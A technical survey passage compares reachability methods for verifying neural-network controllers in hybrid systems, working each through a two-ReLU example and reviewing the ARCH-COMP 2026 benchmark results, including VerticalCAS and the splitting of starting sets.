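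One remedy is to rewrite the whole set with a new parameter at the start of each period, here x = 0.75z₂ with z₂ between −1 and 1. This is exact for one variable, but with several the tool must first enclose the set in a box or parallelotope, which can bring back the wrapping effect. The other remedy is to give every error its own named factor, as zonotopes do, and carry these factors through the network.

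### Verisig: the network as a hybrid automaton

A tool for hybrid systems can analyse a network without any new set operations if the network is itself a hybrid automaton. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, found a way to rewrite sigmoid networks like this. The derivative of the sigmoid σ is σ(1 − σ), so for a neuron with input s, the function g(t) = σ(st) satisfies

g′ = s · g · (1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5.

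At t = 1, g equals σ(s), the neuron's output. For s = 2, for example, g climbs from 0.5 to 0.881.

The automaton has one mode per layer and one extra mode at the start. For each hidden layer, the analysis goes through these steps:

1. A reset computes every neuron's input s from the previous layer's outputs, using the weights and biases. It also sets every g to 0.5 and the clock to 0.
2. The equations for g run for one unit of time.
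3. At t = 1, the automaton jumps to the next layer's mode. After the last hidden layer, the reset writes the network's output into u.

This time is artificial, so the plant's variables must stay constant while the network's modes run. The same construction works for tanh, whose derivative is 1 − tanh², but not for ReLU.

Because the rewriting is exact and all the resets are linear, a Taylor model can carry the dependence on the starting state through the network and back into the plant. The only errors come from the flowpipe computation, for which Ivanov and colleagues used Flow*.

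The drawback is the size of the automaton, which has 2N variables for N neurons per layer, plus a clock and one variable for each output. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and three outputs, like the competition's quadrotor controller, would add 132 variables to the plant's 12, and Flow* would have to go through five modes in every control period. Ivanov and colleagues studied a car that must climb a hill, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. They split the starting positions into 13 parts and verified 12 of them in 465 to 1,424 seconds each. In the remaining part they found a real violation, a start from which the car earned a reward of 88 instead of the required 90.

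### ReachNN: one polynomial for the whole network

Instead of reproducing the network exactly, a tool can replace it with a polynomial of the state plus an error interval. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, use Bernstein polynomials, which need only the network's values on a grid. For a function f on [0, 1] and degree d, the polynomial is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, d.

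The tool encloses the current set of states in a box and fits the polynomial on that box. To bound the error, it divides the box into cells and compares the polynomial with the network at the centre of each cell. It then adds a margin for the rest of the cell, computed from a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the network's output can change. Flow* can then insert the polynomial into its Taylor model of the state.

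In the two-ReLU example, the degree-1 polynomial approximation of the network is exactly −2x. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives a Lipschitz bound of L = 4, twice the magnitude of the true slope. With 800 cells, the error bound is ±0.01 and the half-width after one period is 0.5025. This is close to the exact 0.5 because the method approximates the network as a whole, where the two neurons' bends cancel.

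The number of cells limits this approach to networks with few inputs. For m inputs, each with a range of width w, an error margin δ requires about Lw√m/δ cells along each axis. With L = 4, w = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 3,200 cells in total for two inputs, 41 million for four and 5 × 10²⁵ for twelve.

The method accepts any Lipschitz-continuous network, even one with mixed activation functions. Huang and colleagues tested it on a two-variable plant whose controller combines ReLU and tanh. When they passed on only the network's output intervals, the computed sets grew uncontrollably within 25 control periods. Using the polynomial, they proved that the system reaches its goal after 35 periods.

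### POLAR: Taylor models through every layer

POLAR also represents the control as a polynomial plus an error, but builds it layer by layer, so it does not need a grid over all the inputs. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, start from a Taylor model of the current state, written in terms of the initial state x₀, and repeat four steps for each layer:

1. Multiply the Taylor model by the weights and add the biases.
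2. Find the range of each neuron's input and approximate the activation function on it by a polynomial in one variable.
3. Bound the error of this polynomial.
4. Insert the Taylor model from step 1 into the polynomial, and move terms above the chosen order into the error interval.

The network's output is again a Taylor model in x₀, so the plant analysis can match each control to its initial state. POLAR can approximate smooth activation functions with either a Taylor or a Bernstein polynomial, but ReLU needs the Bernstein form because it has a corner at zero. A Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never lies below the function, and for a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive, the gap is largest at zero. POLAR therefore lowers the polynomial by half that largest gap and adds an error interval of plus or minus the same amount.

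On [−1, 1], the second-order polynomial is (x + 1)²/4. Its value at zero is 0.25, so the error is ±0.125. In the example, the quadratic terms of the two neurons cancel, which leaves u = −2x ± 0.5, and the half-width after one period is 0.625. First-order polynomials give 0.75, the same as the zonotope.

Error intervals can also grow inside the network. Each time a layer multiplies them by its weights, ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic encloses the result in a new box. POLAR instead keeps the original intervals and the weight matrices that act on them as separate symbols, and evaluates the product only when computing a range. Flow* uses the same idea for its time steps.

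There is some disagreement over whether Taylor models are the best way to analyze the network. In 2023 Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express, a faster version of POLAR with parallel computation, with six other tools, and reported that it was the most efficient and gave the tightest sets. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) argues that Taylor models in a network are too loose at first order and too expensive at higher orders, and uses CROWN instead. The 2023 comparison does not settle this because it passed only CROWN's output intervals to Flow*, so CROWN's linear bounds never reached the plant analysis.

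### JuliaReach: converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert sets twice in every control period. Simply enclosing the state set in a box would discard all dependencies between the state variables. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) limits this loss with a "structured zonotope". For n variables, it has n generators in any direction and n generators parallel to the axes, so it is the sum of a parallelotope and a box.

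Their example is a Taylor model with no error interval and with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1:

p₁ = 1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁²
p₂ = 1.2 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₂²

The linear terms become the generators (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8). Each quadratic term lies between 0 and 0.6, so the tool adds the midpoint, 0.3, to each coordinate of the centre, which becomes (2.0, 1.5), and covers the remaining ±0.3 with a box. An error interval in the Taylor model would go into the same box.

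The way back is exact. The centre and the slanted generators become a linear polynomial, and the box becomes the error interval:

p₁ = 2.0 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ ± 0.3
p₂ = 1.5 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ ± 0.3

The full loop for one control period is:

1. Evaluate the plant's Taylor model at the sampling time.
2. Convert a copy of it to a structured zonotope.
3. Apply any preprocessing. The cruise controller, for example, needs the distance between two cars, which is a linear map of the state. For nonlinear preprocessing, such as taking the sine of an angle, the tool can process the Taylor model before step 2.
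4. Pass the zonotope through the network and apply any postprocessing to the output.
5. Reduce the output to a structured zonotope and convert it to a Taylor model of the control inputs.
6. Combine this with the original Taylor model of the state from step 1, and treat the control inputs as extra variables with derivative zero.
7. Compute the flowpipe for one period, then drop the control inputs.

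Step 6 is the main improvement over chaining two tools. Only the network's input lacks the quadratic terms that the zonotope could not represent. The plant analysis continues with the original Taylor model, which preserves the relations between the state variables.

Schilling and colleagues' method loses the link between the state and the control because it defines the control's Taylor model over separate parameters, one for each control input. In the two-ReLU example, the network analysis returns u = −2z ± 1, where z is the state's parameter. The conversion replaces z with a new parameter y, so the state after one period is z − 0.5y ± 0.25, with a half-width of 1.75. This is a looser bound than passing on the exact output range would give. Wang and colleagues likewise place JuliaReach among the tools that compute ranges rather than functions of the initial state.

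A library could fix this with a fairly small change. Each layer of the zonotope analysis rescales or mixes the rows of the generator matrix and appends new columns for its errors, but the first columns still correspond to the state's parameters. If the order reduction in step 5 left these columns alone, step 6 could reuse z instead of introducing y. The new state would be 0.5z ± 0.25, with a half-width of 0.75. The plant and network algorithms could stay the same, because the join only uses the complete sets they return.

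### CROWN-Reach: linear bounds in a Taylor model

If CROWN's lower and upper bounds have the same slope, they are equivalent to a first-order Taylor model, which is a linear function plus an interval. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN-Reach combines such bounds symbolically with Flow*'s Taylor models. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* describes the same kind of join.

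Standard CROWN takes a box as its input set, but the current state is a Taylor model c + Az + I, whose variables depend on each other. The parameters z do form a box, so the tool certifies an equivalent network that takes z as input and includes the map from z to the state. The resulting bounds are functions of z. If the Taylor model has higher-order terms, the tool first encloses them in an interval, which discards the dependence between those terms and the control.

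For an undecided ReLU, CROWN can choose the slope α of the lower line. In the two-ReLU example, using the same α for both neurons gives three bands of equal width for three values of α, but very different results for the plant:

| α | Bounds on u | Half-width after one period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x ± 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −2x ± 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −3x ± 1 | 0.50 |

The last row is exact, even though −3x approximates the network poorly, because the band's error happens to fall on the side that does not widen the next set of states. A tool that optimises α for the network alone cannot detect this, because the best slope depends on how the plant responds to the control.

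Li and colleagues avoid the problem in discrete time by passing the controller and the plant to alpha-beta-CROWN as one function. For the example, this function is x + 0.25N(x), where N is the network, and optimising its bounds gives α = 1. A nonlinear plant in continuous time has no such formula, so the tool would also have to bound the error of a numerical integration step. A library could still use the idea by trying several slopes and keeping the one that gives the narrowest set at the end of the period.

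### CORA: polynomial zonotopes throughout

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the plant and the network, so it doesn't need to convert between set types. Each layer adds error terms but keeps the factors that describe the state. These factors have identification numbers, which let CORA combine the state and the control in one set without losing track of which values belong together. In the example, the ready-made quadratic formula for ReLU gives u = −2x ± 0.5 and a half-width of 0.625 after one period, the same as POLAR with second-order polynomials.

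Dependencies get lost when the set becomes too large and order reduction replaces some of its terms with independent generators. Wang and colleagues classify CORA as a range method because its factors are not the variables of the initial state, rather than because of this loss. The choice of factors matters less for the closed loop than the term "range method" suggests, because the analysis only has to preserve the control's dependence on the current state.

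The choice of polynomial can also decide whether a requirement is proved. Xie and Alanwar kept the polynomial-zonotope computation fixed and replaced only the Taylor approximation of each nonlinear function with a Chebyshev one, which changed the results for some closed-loop requirements from "unknown" to "proved". Their proofs cover a discrete-time model in which a Runge–Kutta formula advances the plant. To cover the continuous plant, a tool would also have to enclose the formula's error and the plant's motion between steps.

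The table compares the methods for sampled controllers. The last column applies each method's published rules to the two-ReLU example.

| Method | What gets lost between network and plant | Activation functions | Half-width after one period (exact: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig | Nothing in the rewriting; the flowpipe adds errors | Sigmoid, tanh | Not applicable to ReLU |
| ReachNN | The error's link to the state | Any that make the network Lipschitz continuous | 0.5025 with 800 cells |
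| POLAR | The error's link to the state, and terms above the chosen order | Any continuous function | 0.625 at second order |
| JuliaReach | The link between state and control | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | 1.75 |
| CROWN-Reach | Nonlinear dependence of the control on the state | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and others | 0.5 to 1, depending on α |
| CORA | Terms that order reduction removes | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | 0.625 |

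One period of a one-variable plant gives no information about speed, and the ranking can change for larger networks. For instance, ReachNN cannot be used for most of the competition's controllers because of its grid.

### immrax: following the bounds as a trajectory

*immrax* (2024) presents a toolbox that treats the closed loop as a single differential equation, x′ = f(x, N(x)), and embeds it in a larger system whose variables are the bounds of the reachable set. In the simplest version, the bounds form a box, and a system with n variables becomes one with 2n, a lower and an upper bound for each. Each upper bound increases at least as fast as its variable does anywhere on the corresponding face of the box, and each lower bound increases no faster than its variable does anywhere on the opposite face, so one trajectory of the larger system encloses all trajectories of the original.

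In the example, the upper bound b follows b′ = −2b, because b is the only state on that face of the set. The lower bound follows the same equation, so after one second the set is [−e⁻², e⁻²], or about ±0.135, which is exact for continuous feedback. No separate set of controls passes between the network and the plant, so the dependency between them is preserved at the bounds.

A box loses the relations between variables, so immrax's second method uses polytopes. It linearises the system around a central trajectory and bounds the network using CROWN with equal slopes. In 2026 immrax's developers applied their methods to controllers with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activation functions.

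### Continuous feedback is a different system

immrax assumes that the controller reacts at every instant, so its result for the example is not a bound on the sampled loop. After one second the sampled state lies within ±0.0625, while with continuous feedback it lies within ±0.135. Here sampling brings the state to zero faster, but it can also make a stable loop unstable. With a control period of 1.25, each period multiplies the state by 1 − 2 × 1.25 = −1.5, so the state grows without limit. Continuous feedback with the same network always converges.

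This is why immrax falsifies the competition's single pendulum while the other three tools verify it. The results do not contradict each other, because they concern different systems.

Sasaki and colleagues name attitude control as a second benchmark where the feedback assumption matters, but their results table lists immrax's outcome as "falsified" while their text describes the benchmark as verified. Because of this inconsistency, the benchmark is not good evidence that the assumption makes a difference.

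A user could extend a continuous-feedback analysis to a sampled controller by adding a disturbance that bounds the error from using an old reading. In the example, |u| is at most 2 during the first period, so the state moves by at most 0.5 before the next reading, and the held control differs from −2x by at most 1. Analysing x′ = −2x + w with w between −1 and 1 covers the sampled loop and gives a half-width of 0.80 after 0.25 s. This bound is sound but loose, since the true half-width is 0.5. Shorter control periods make the disturbance smaller.

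## When the network picks the mode or the plant switches

The methods for joining a network to a plant assume one network and one differential equation in each control period. This assumption fails when the plant switches, as when a car changes gear, or when the network picks the mode, as when it chooses between heating and cooling. Current tools offer little support for either case. Eleven of the twelve neural benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues reported on in 2026 have a continuous plant without guards. The pipeline in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* also describes the plant by a single equation, x′ = f(x, u).

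The twelfth benchmark, VerticalCAS, comes closest to the missing combination. It models a collision warning system for pilots and has nine networks. CORA and JuliaReach have no native support for its several controllers and discrete time steps, so their developers wrote custom code for it.

### VerticalCAS: nine networks and a pilot

An aircraft with the warning system meets an intruder that flies level. The state consists of the intruder's relative altitude h in feet, the aircraft's own climb rate v in feet per second, the time τ until the two are no longer horizontally separated, and the last advisory. Every second, the model goes through five steps:

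1. The last advisory selects one of the nine ReLU networks. Each has five hidden layers of 20 neurons.
2. The network reads h, v and τ and returns nine scores, one for each possible advisory.
3. The advisory with the highest score becomes the new one.
4. The pilot chooses an acceleration a that the new advisory allows.
5. The state changes to h − v − a/2, v + a and τ − 1.

| New advisory | Accelerations the pilot may choose (g = 32.2 ft/s²) |
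|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −g/8, 0 or g/8 |
| Do not climb; descend at 1500 | −g/3, −7g/24 or −g/4 |
| Do not descend; climb at 1500 | g/4, 7g/24 or g/3 |
| Strengthen descent to 1500 or 2500 | −g/3 |
| Strengthen climb to 1500 or 2500 | g/3 |

For every advisory except "clear of conflict", the acceleration is zero if the advisory repeats the last one and the climb rate already complies.

Two details in the 2026 description are worth checking before rebuilding the benchmark from it. The printed equation adds a second to τ at each step, although the text says τ decreases. The description also gives the advisories in feet per second, but a climb at 1500 ft/s would be faster than sound. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) uses feet per minute for climb rates, and 1500 ft/min is 25 ft/s.

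At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 ft below the aircraft, which is descending at one of four rates. The vertical distance must exceed 100 ft after each of the next ten steps, whatever the pilot chooses. The pilot has up to three choices per step, so there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices. The organisers therefore let tools assume either that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or that the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder, which they call the worst case.

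| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Always middle | Always "worst" | Every choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Verified | Verified | Open |
| −22.5 | Verified | Falsified | Falsified |
| −25.5 | Falsified | Falsified | Falsified |
| −28.5 | Falsified | Falsified | Falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both strategies, but JuliaReach ran only the middle one. Their results agree, and no run took more than 0.4 seconds. immrax has no result for this benchmark. The last column follows from the other two, because one permitted sequence that leads to a violation refutes the full requirement.

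A hand calculation explains the pattern. Suppose the networks advise a climb at 1500 from the first second, and the aircraft starts 129 ft above the intruder with v = −22.5. With the middle acceleration, the distance falls to 102.8 ft after two seconds and then grows. With the weakest acceleration, g/4, it falls to 97.7 ft after three seconds. The same assumption reproduces the other six outcomes in the table.

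At −25.5 ft/s, even the strongest climb, g/3 from the start, leaves only 99.5 ft after two seconds. No network could prevent the violation at this speed or at −28.5 ft/s, so these two cases test whether a tool can find a violation, not how good the networks are.

The case of −19.5 remains open because the "worst" strategy looks only one step ahead. A pilot who climbs harder at first could bring the networks to "clear of conflict" sooner and then start to descend again, and a proof has to cover such sequences too.

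In the original model, the pilot may choose any acceleration between g/4 and g/3 after a climb advisory. A tool can avoid 59,049 separate runs by treating this choice as a disturbance and adding one zonotope generator per step. The resulting set covers all three accelerations, so the tool needs to branch only when the advisory itself is uncertain. Methods for neural agents that act in discrete steps may also work. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, report checking time-bounded requirements about ten times faster than earlier methods.

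CROWN-Reach never branches on this benchmark. At each step, it bounds the scores and checks that the network can select only one advisory for the whole set of states. This works here because the initial altitudes span only 4 ft and the tool fixes the pilot's choice. The result therefore does not show that CROWN-Reach could handle a set in which different states receive different advisories.

### Splitting the set where the decision changes

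An advisory wins if its score is at least as high as each of the other eight. The tool should bound the differences between scores, because comparing their ranges separately can produce branches for advisories the network would never choose. If one score is s and another is s + 1, with s between 0 and 4, the ranges [0, 4] and [1, 5] overlap, although the second score is always higher. Zonotopes and linear bounds can detect this because they can express both scores in terms of the same s.

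If more than one advisory can win, the tool has to divide the set of states. Take the plant x′ = u, with x between −1 and 1 and a network that chooses u = −1 or u = 1 every 0.5 s. The score for −1 minus the score for 1 is exactly 2x, so the controller pushes x towards zero. Suppose the tool can only bound this difference as 2x ± 0.4. Then u = −1 is possible for x ≥ −0.2, and u = 1 is possible for x ≤ 0.2. A tool that splits the set follows each advisory only from the states where it is possible, while a simpler tool follows both from the whole set.

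| Periods | Exact range of x | Set split at the decision | Whole set in both branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.7 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.5 | ±0.7 | ±2.0 |
| 3 | ±0.5 | ±0.7 | ±2.5 |

Without splitting, the tool must account for the case where the controller pushes x = 1 further from zero. The set stops growing at ±2.5 only because some branches are by then so far from zero that a single choice remains.

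The closest published template for a library is by Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. They analyse ACAS Xu, which tells drones how to turn to avoid another aircraft. In their version, the previous command selects one of five networks, and the lowest of five scores determines the next turn rate: 0, ±1.5 or ±3 degrees per second. The controller needs time to compute, so a command takes effect one second after the reading on which it is based. The algorithm stores pairs of a box of states and a command, and processes each pair as follows:

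1. Enclose the motion over the next second under the held command. Several shorter steps cover every instant in between.
2. Pass the box from the start of the second through the network that belongs to the held command.
3. List every command whose score could be the lowest.
4. For each of them, create a new pair from that command and the box at the end of the second.

Because there are only five commands, the pairs can preserve the link between states and held input as far as a box allows. But step 4 assigns the whole box to every command, so the analysis has the weakness shown in the table's last column.

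The delay also makes splitting harder. The decision depends on the state at the start of the second, but the new branch begins at the end of that second. With boxes, the tool would have to divide the set first and compute a separate flowpipe for each part. A constrained zonotope can avoid this if its factors still describe the starting state. The tool then computes one flowpipe and adds the inequalities between the scores as constraints on the final set.

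Jiang, at RWTH Aachen University, used the HyPro library to build a similar analysis. The network chooses the plant's mode in each control period, and it is the only cause of switching because Jiang removed all guards and invariants from the plant. The network outputs a single number, which a staircase function rounds to the nearest of several constants. Each constant selects a differential equation.

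In the thermostat example, the number of branches rises to 12 within 20 control periods. The result is "unknown" because the computed sets cross the lower temperature limit, although sampled runs stay above it. The second example, a nuclear reactor with two cooling rods, has one branch for the first ten periods, but the number then grows from 3 to 38 in six periods. The result is again "unknown" because the computed sets reach both temperature limits, although the sampled runs are safe.

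More precise set shapes barely help. Replacing boxes with polytopes stored as vertices raised the reactor analysis's run time from 7 to 93 seconds but reduced the area of the computed temperature sets over time by less than 2%. Jiang attributes the thermostat's false alarm to the network's discrete choice of mode, because the analysis passes the full set to every mode the network might choose.

A small change to the algorithm could remove much of this excess. Jiang passes the states through the network as star sets, and restricting the last neuron's output to one stair adds two linear inequalities to the star. Because the star's factors here are the state variables, these inequalities also describe which states lead to that mode, so the plant analysis could continue with only those states.

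Rounding the state avoids the split. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, approximate the closed loop by rounding the state to a grid, so every state in a cell receives the same advisory. Working backwards from collisions, they found that the early prototype was unsafe even with perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight. Their analysis covers the rounded system, so a proof of safety for the original would also have to bound the effect of rounding.

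### What each branch has to remember

With modes, guards and several networks, a set of states no longer determines what happens next. Each branch also needs:

- the plant's current mode;
- the held input, including how it depends on the state;
- the last advisory, if it selects the next network or limits the next choice;
- any command that the controller has computed but not yet applied;
- the time of the next reading.

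Without merging, the number of branches can grow exponentially. In Clavière and colleagues' example, the controller chooses one of five commands every second for 20 seconds, which allows 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, command sequences. If the tool merges all branches that have the same command, at most five remain after each second. Merging by mode would similarly reduce Jiang's 38 reactor branches to at most four.

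The best time to merge branches is just before a reading, when they all have the same clock value and the network is about to replace the held input. The tool can then drop the old input and merge the states of all branches in the same plant mode. If it merges just after the network has acted, it may pair every state with every input, unless the merged set's representation preserves the relation between states and inputs.

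This rule needs an extra condition for the aircraft systems. In VerticalCAS, two branches may merge only if they also have the same last advisory, because branches with different last advisories use different networks. In Clavière and colleagues' model, the pending command must match as well. Merging still adds states that no run can reach, so a library should let users choose how many branches to keep.

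### A guard crossed while the input is held

If the plant has its own guards, a jump can happen between two readings. Suppose a cart follows x′ = u on smooth ground and x′ = 0.5u on rough ground, which begins at x = 1. The network computes u = 2 − x and holds it for 0.5 s. At one reading, x lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so u lies between 1.2 and 1.6. The cart reaches the rough ground between 0.17 and 0.38 s later, depending on its position at that reading.

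| Treatment of the jump | Range of x at the next reading |
|---|---|
| Exact | 1.100 to 1.200 |
| One merged set with slanted sides | 1.088 to 1.200 |
| One merged box | 1.075 to 1.267 |
| Network evaluated again at the jump | 1.063 to 1.167 |

The box includes the strongest input paired with the earliest crossing, although the cart that crosses first has the weakest input. A set with slanted sides, such as a zonotope over the input and the crossing time, keeps most of this relation.

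The last row is unsound because it misses the states between 1.167 and 1.200. A developer can easily make this mistake by reusing a closed-loop routine that calls the network whenever a new flowpipe starts. To avoid it, the library can treat the held input and the sampling clock as state variables that the plant's own jumps leave unchanged.

Restarting the clock at the jump would also be wrong, because the next reading would then happen 0.67 to 0.88 s after the last one instead of 0.5 s. Every branch has to stop at the same multiple of the control period, however many guards it has crossed. The library should calculate this time by multiplying the period by the number of periods, because repeated addition accumulates rounding errors. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, adding 0.1 ten times gives slightly less than 1.

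Sometimes only part of the reachable set has crossed the guard when the controller samples the state. The tool then has to pass two branches through the network, one for each plant mode, and each may split again if the network's output is discrete.

### Networks in resets and guards

The controller's update, u := N(x), is a reset, and existing tools accept only certain resets. HyPro analyzes linear systems, while Flow* accepts polynomial resets. A ReLU network is neither linear nor polynomial, but its output can be bounded using the form Kx + c + e, where e is a bounded error. Any tool that can apply a linear map and add an error set can use these bounds as a reset.

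K, c and e are valid only for the set on which the tool computed them, so the reset formula changes in every period. A model file with fixed resets, such as SpaceEx's, cannot express this. The library needs a reset function that takes the current branch and returns one or more new branches, each with its own set and mode.

Verisig, by Ivanov and colleagues, rewrites sigmoid and tanh networks as hybrid automata and needs no new reset types. The plant can have its own guards because the network and plant together form an ordinary hybrid automaton. The network can also choose a mode by highest score, since comparing two outputs gives a linear guard. But the network's modes have to encode which mode the plant was in, so the already large automaton needs a copy of them for each plant mode.

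*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) provides a more general pattern for nonlinear resets. The controller it studies has no network. It plans several inputs ahead and improves the plan by gradient descent, with five updates per control period for a quadrotor and eight for a pole balanced on a cart. The paper makes the planned inputs part of the state and treats each update as a discrete transition, enclosed with a Taylor model. Over 5 seconds at ten readings per second, the cart-pole model goes through 400 updates. A library could process a network's layers in the same way. But the transitions in the paper always follow the same order, so its method never has to split sets or manage branches.

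A network can also appear in a guard. If the tool evaluates the guard only at readings, the task is the same as splitting the set by the network's decision. If the condition applies at every instant, the tool has to bound the network on every piece of the flowpipe and find where its output crosses the threshold. Jiang rejected calling the network for each piece because it would take too much computation.

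Hybrid zonotopes could store all branches in a single set. They originated in work on mixed logical dynamical systems, which combine continuous variables with logical conditions. Zhang and Xu use two-valued factors to record whether a neuron is on or off, and such factors could also record the plant's mode and the chosen advisory. But the time for a safety check can grow exponentially with the number of these factors. A VerticalCAS network has 100 ReLU neurons, so even one fixed sequence of ten advisories could add 1,000 of them.

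## What the tools can verify in 2026

In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted twelve benchmarks in ARCH-COMP's neural category, the same twelve as in 2025. Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools, but they ran all four on one 64-core server, so the times are comparable apart from differences between programming languages.

As in the linear category, developers tune their own tools for each benchmark, and the reported times exclude that work. JuliaReach's error tolerance, for example, ranges from 10⁻⁹ for the double pendulum to 0.5 for a spacecraft. The neural category's *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* proposed a comparison on unseen benchmarks without tuning, but the 2026 competition again used known benchmarks and tuned settings.

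The competition's controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also tests larger ones, up to twice that size. Controllers that work from camera images are much harder to verify. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes an emergency brake whose network reads a generated image of the road. Earlier work divided the brake's possible states into 10,000 cells and could neither prove nor refute safety for 3,868 of them.

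### Results

Seven of the twelve benchmarks show the range of difficulty:

| Benchmark | Requirement | State variables | Control periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s while the car ahead brakes | 6 | 50 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | Keep a cart with a rotating weight within ±2 in every variable for 20 s | 4 | 20 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Keep all angles and angular velocities between −1.7 and 2 for 1 s | 4 | 20 |
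| Quadrotor | Reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 s and stay there | 12 | 50 |
| Docking | Stay below a speed limit that falls as the target gets closer, for 40 s | 4 | 40 |
| Navigation | Avoid an obstacle and be in the goal area after 6 s | 4 | 30 |
| Cart-pole | Hold a pole almost exactly upright from 8 to 10 s | 4 | 500 |

The next table gives each tool's proof time in seconds. A dash means the tool has no reported result. All of immrax's proofs assume that the controller acts continuously.

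| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | — |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | Not proved | 67 | 825 | — |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | Not proved | — |
| Docking | Not proved | — | Not proved | — |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | Not proved | — |
| Navigation, set-based training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
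| Cart-pole | 227, from a smaller starting set | Not proved | — | — |

Some benchmarks have several controllers, so there are 15 cases without VerticalCAS. CROWN-Reach settled 13 of them, CORA 12 and JuliaReach 11, either by proving the property or by finding a violation. JuliaReach's total includes the unicycle, a car model, for which it assumed a constant disturbance instead of a varying one. No tool settled docking or cart-pole for the full starting set.

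Cruise control is easy to verify partly because the cars start at least 79 m apart, while the required distance at the start is at most 52.3 m. A fairly loose enclosure can therefore be enough.

The tools can also find violations quickly. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to show that the double pendulum's "more robust" controller violates its requirement, which is stricter than the one for the "less robust" controller. It started from the highest initial value of every variable and followed that single run for 18 control periods. A set that starts as a point stays narrow, so the tool avoids most of the over-approximation that makes proofs hard. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation in a twelve-variable airplane model in under 7 seconds.

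### Splitting the starting set

A tool that splits the starting set has to prove the requirement for every part. Narrower sets help because nonlinear functions are closer to linear on them and fewer ReLU neurons have inputs that could be either positive or negative.

For TORA's ReLU controller, JuliaReach splits the starting set into 240 parts by dividing the ranges of the four variables into 4, 4, 3 and 5 intervals. Each part is between 0.02 and 0.033 wide in every variable. TORA's other two controllers have starting sets of about this size, and JuliaReach verifies each in about 0.1 seconds without splitting. Their requirement and time horizon differ from the ReLU controller's, but the comparison suggests that much of the difficulty of verifying the ReLU controller comes from the width of its starting set.

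The number of parts multiplies across dimensions. Dividing each range into four gives 256 parts for four variables and almost 17 million for twelve. Tools therefore split only some of the variables:

| Benchmark | Tool | Intervals per variable | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 | 240 |
| Unicycle | JuliaReach | 3 × 1 × 7 × 1 | 21 |
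| Double pendulum, "less robust" | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 | 72 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 225 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | CROWN-Reach | 40 × 16 × 1 × 1 | 640 |
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 1,024 |

Running time depends on the time each part takes as well as the number of parts. JuliaReach takes about 0.27 seconds per part for TORA and 11.5 seconds for the double pendulum, where its much stricter tolerance forces shorter time steps. It also analyses the parts one after another, although they are independent. Spreading them evenly over the server's 64 cores could ideally cut the TORA analysis from 66 seconds to a little over one.

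A tool can also split sets that it computes later in the run, as Akinwande and colleagues do in CLIPPER, their verifier for discrete-time systems. They compared both kinds of splitting on two benchmarks, a unicycle and attitude control of a rotating rigid body, with 96 parts each time. Allowing later splits reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 for the unicycle and 1.7 for attitude control, but the analysis took 25% and 15% longer, respectively.

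CLIPPER can also split on whether a neuron is on or off, but it never did so on the competition's benchmarks. Akinwande and colleagues found that most of the error came from bounding the plant. In the unicycle's controller, the first pass left only 7 of 500 neurons undecided. The plant may account for so much of the error partly because CLIPPER stores its reachable sets as boxes, so the plant's share could be different in CORA or JuliaReach.

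### The quadrotor: six uncertain variables

The quadrotor's three positions and three velocities can each start within ±0.4, while its angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach split this set of starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes to analyse them, even in parallel. JuliaReach proved the requirement only with all six ranges cut to ±0.004.

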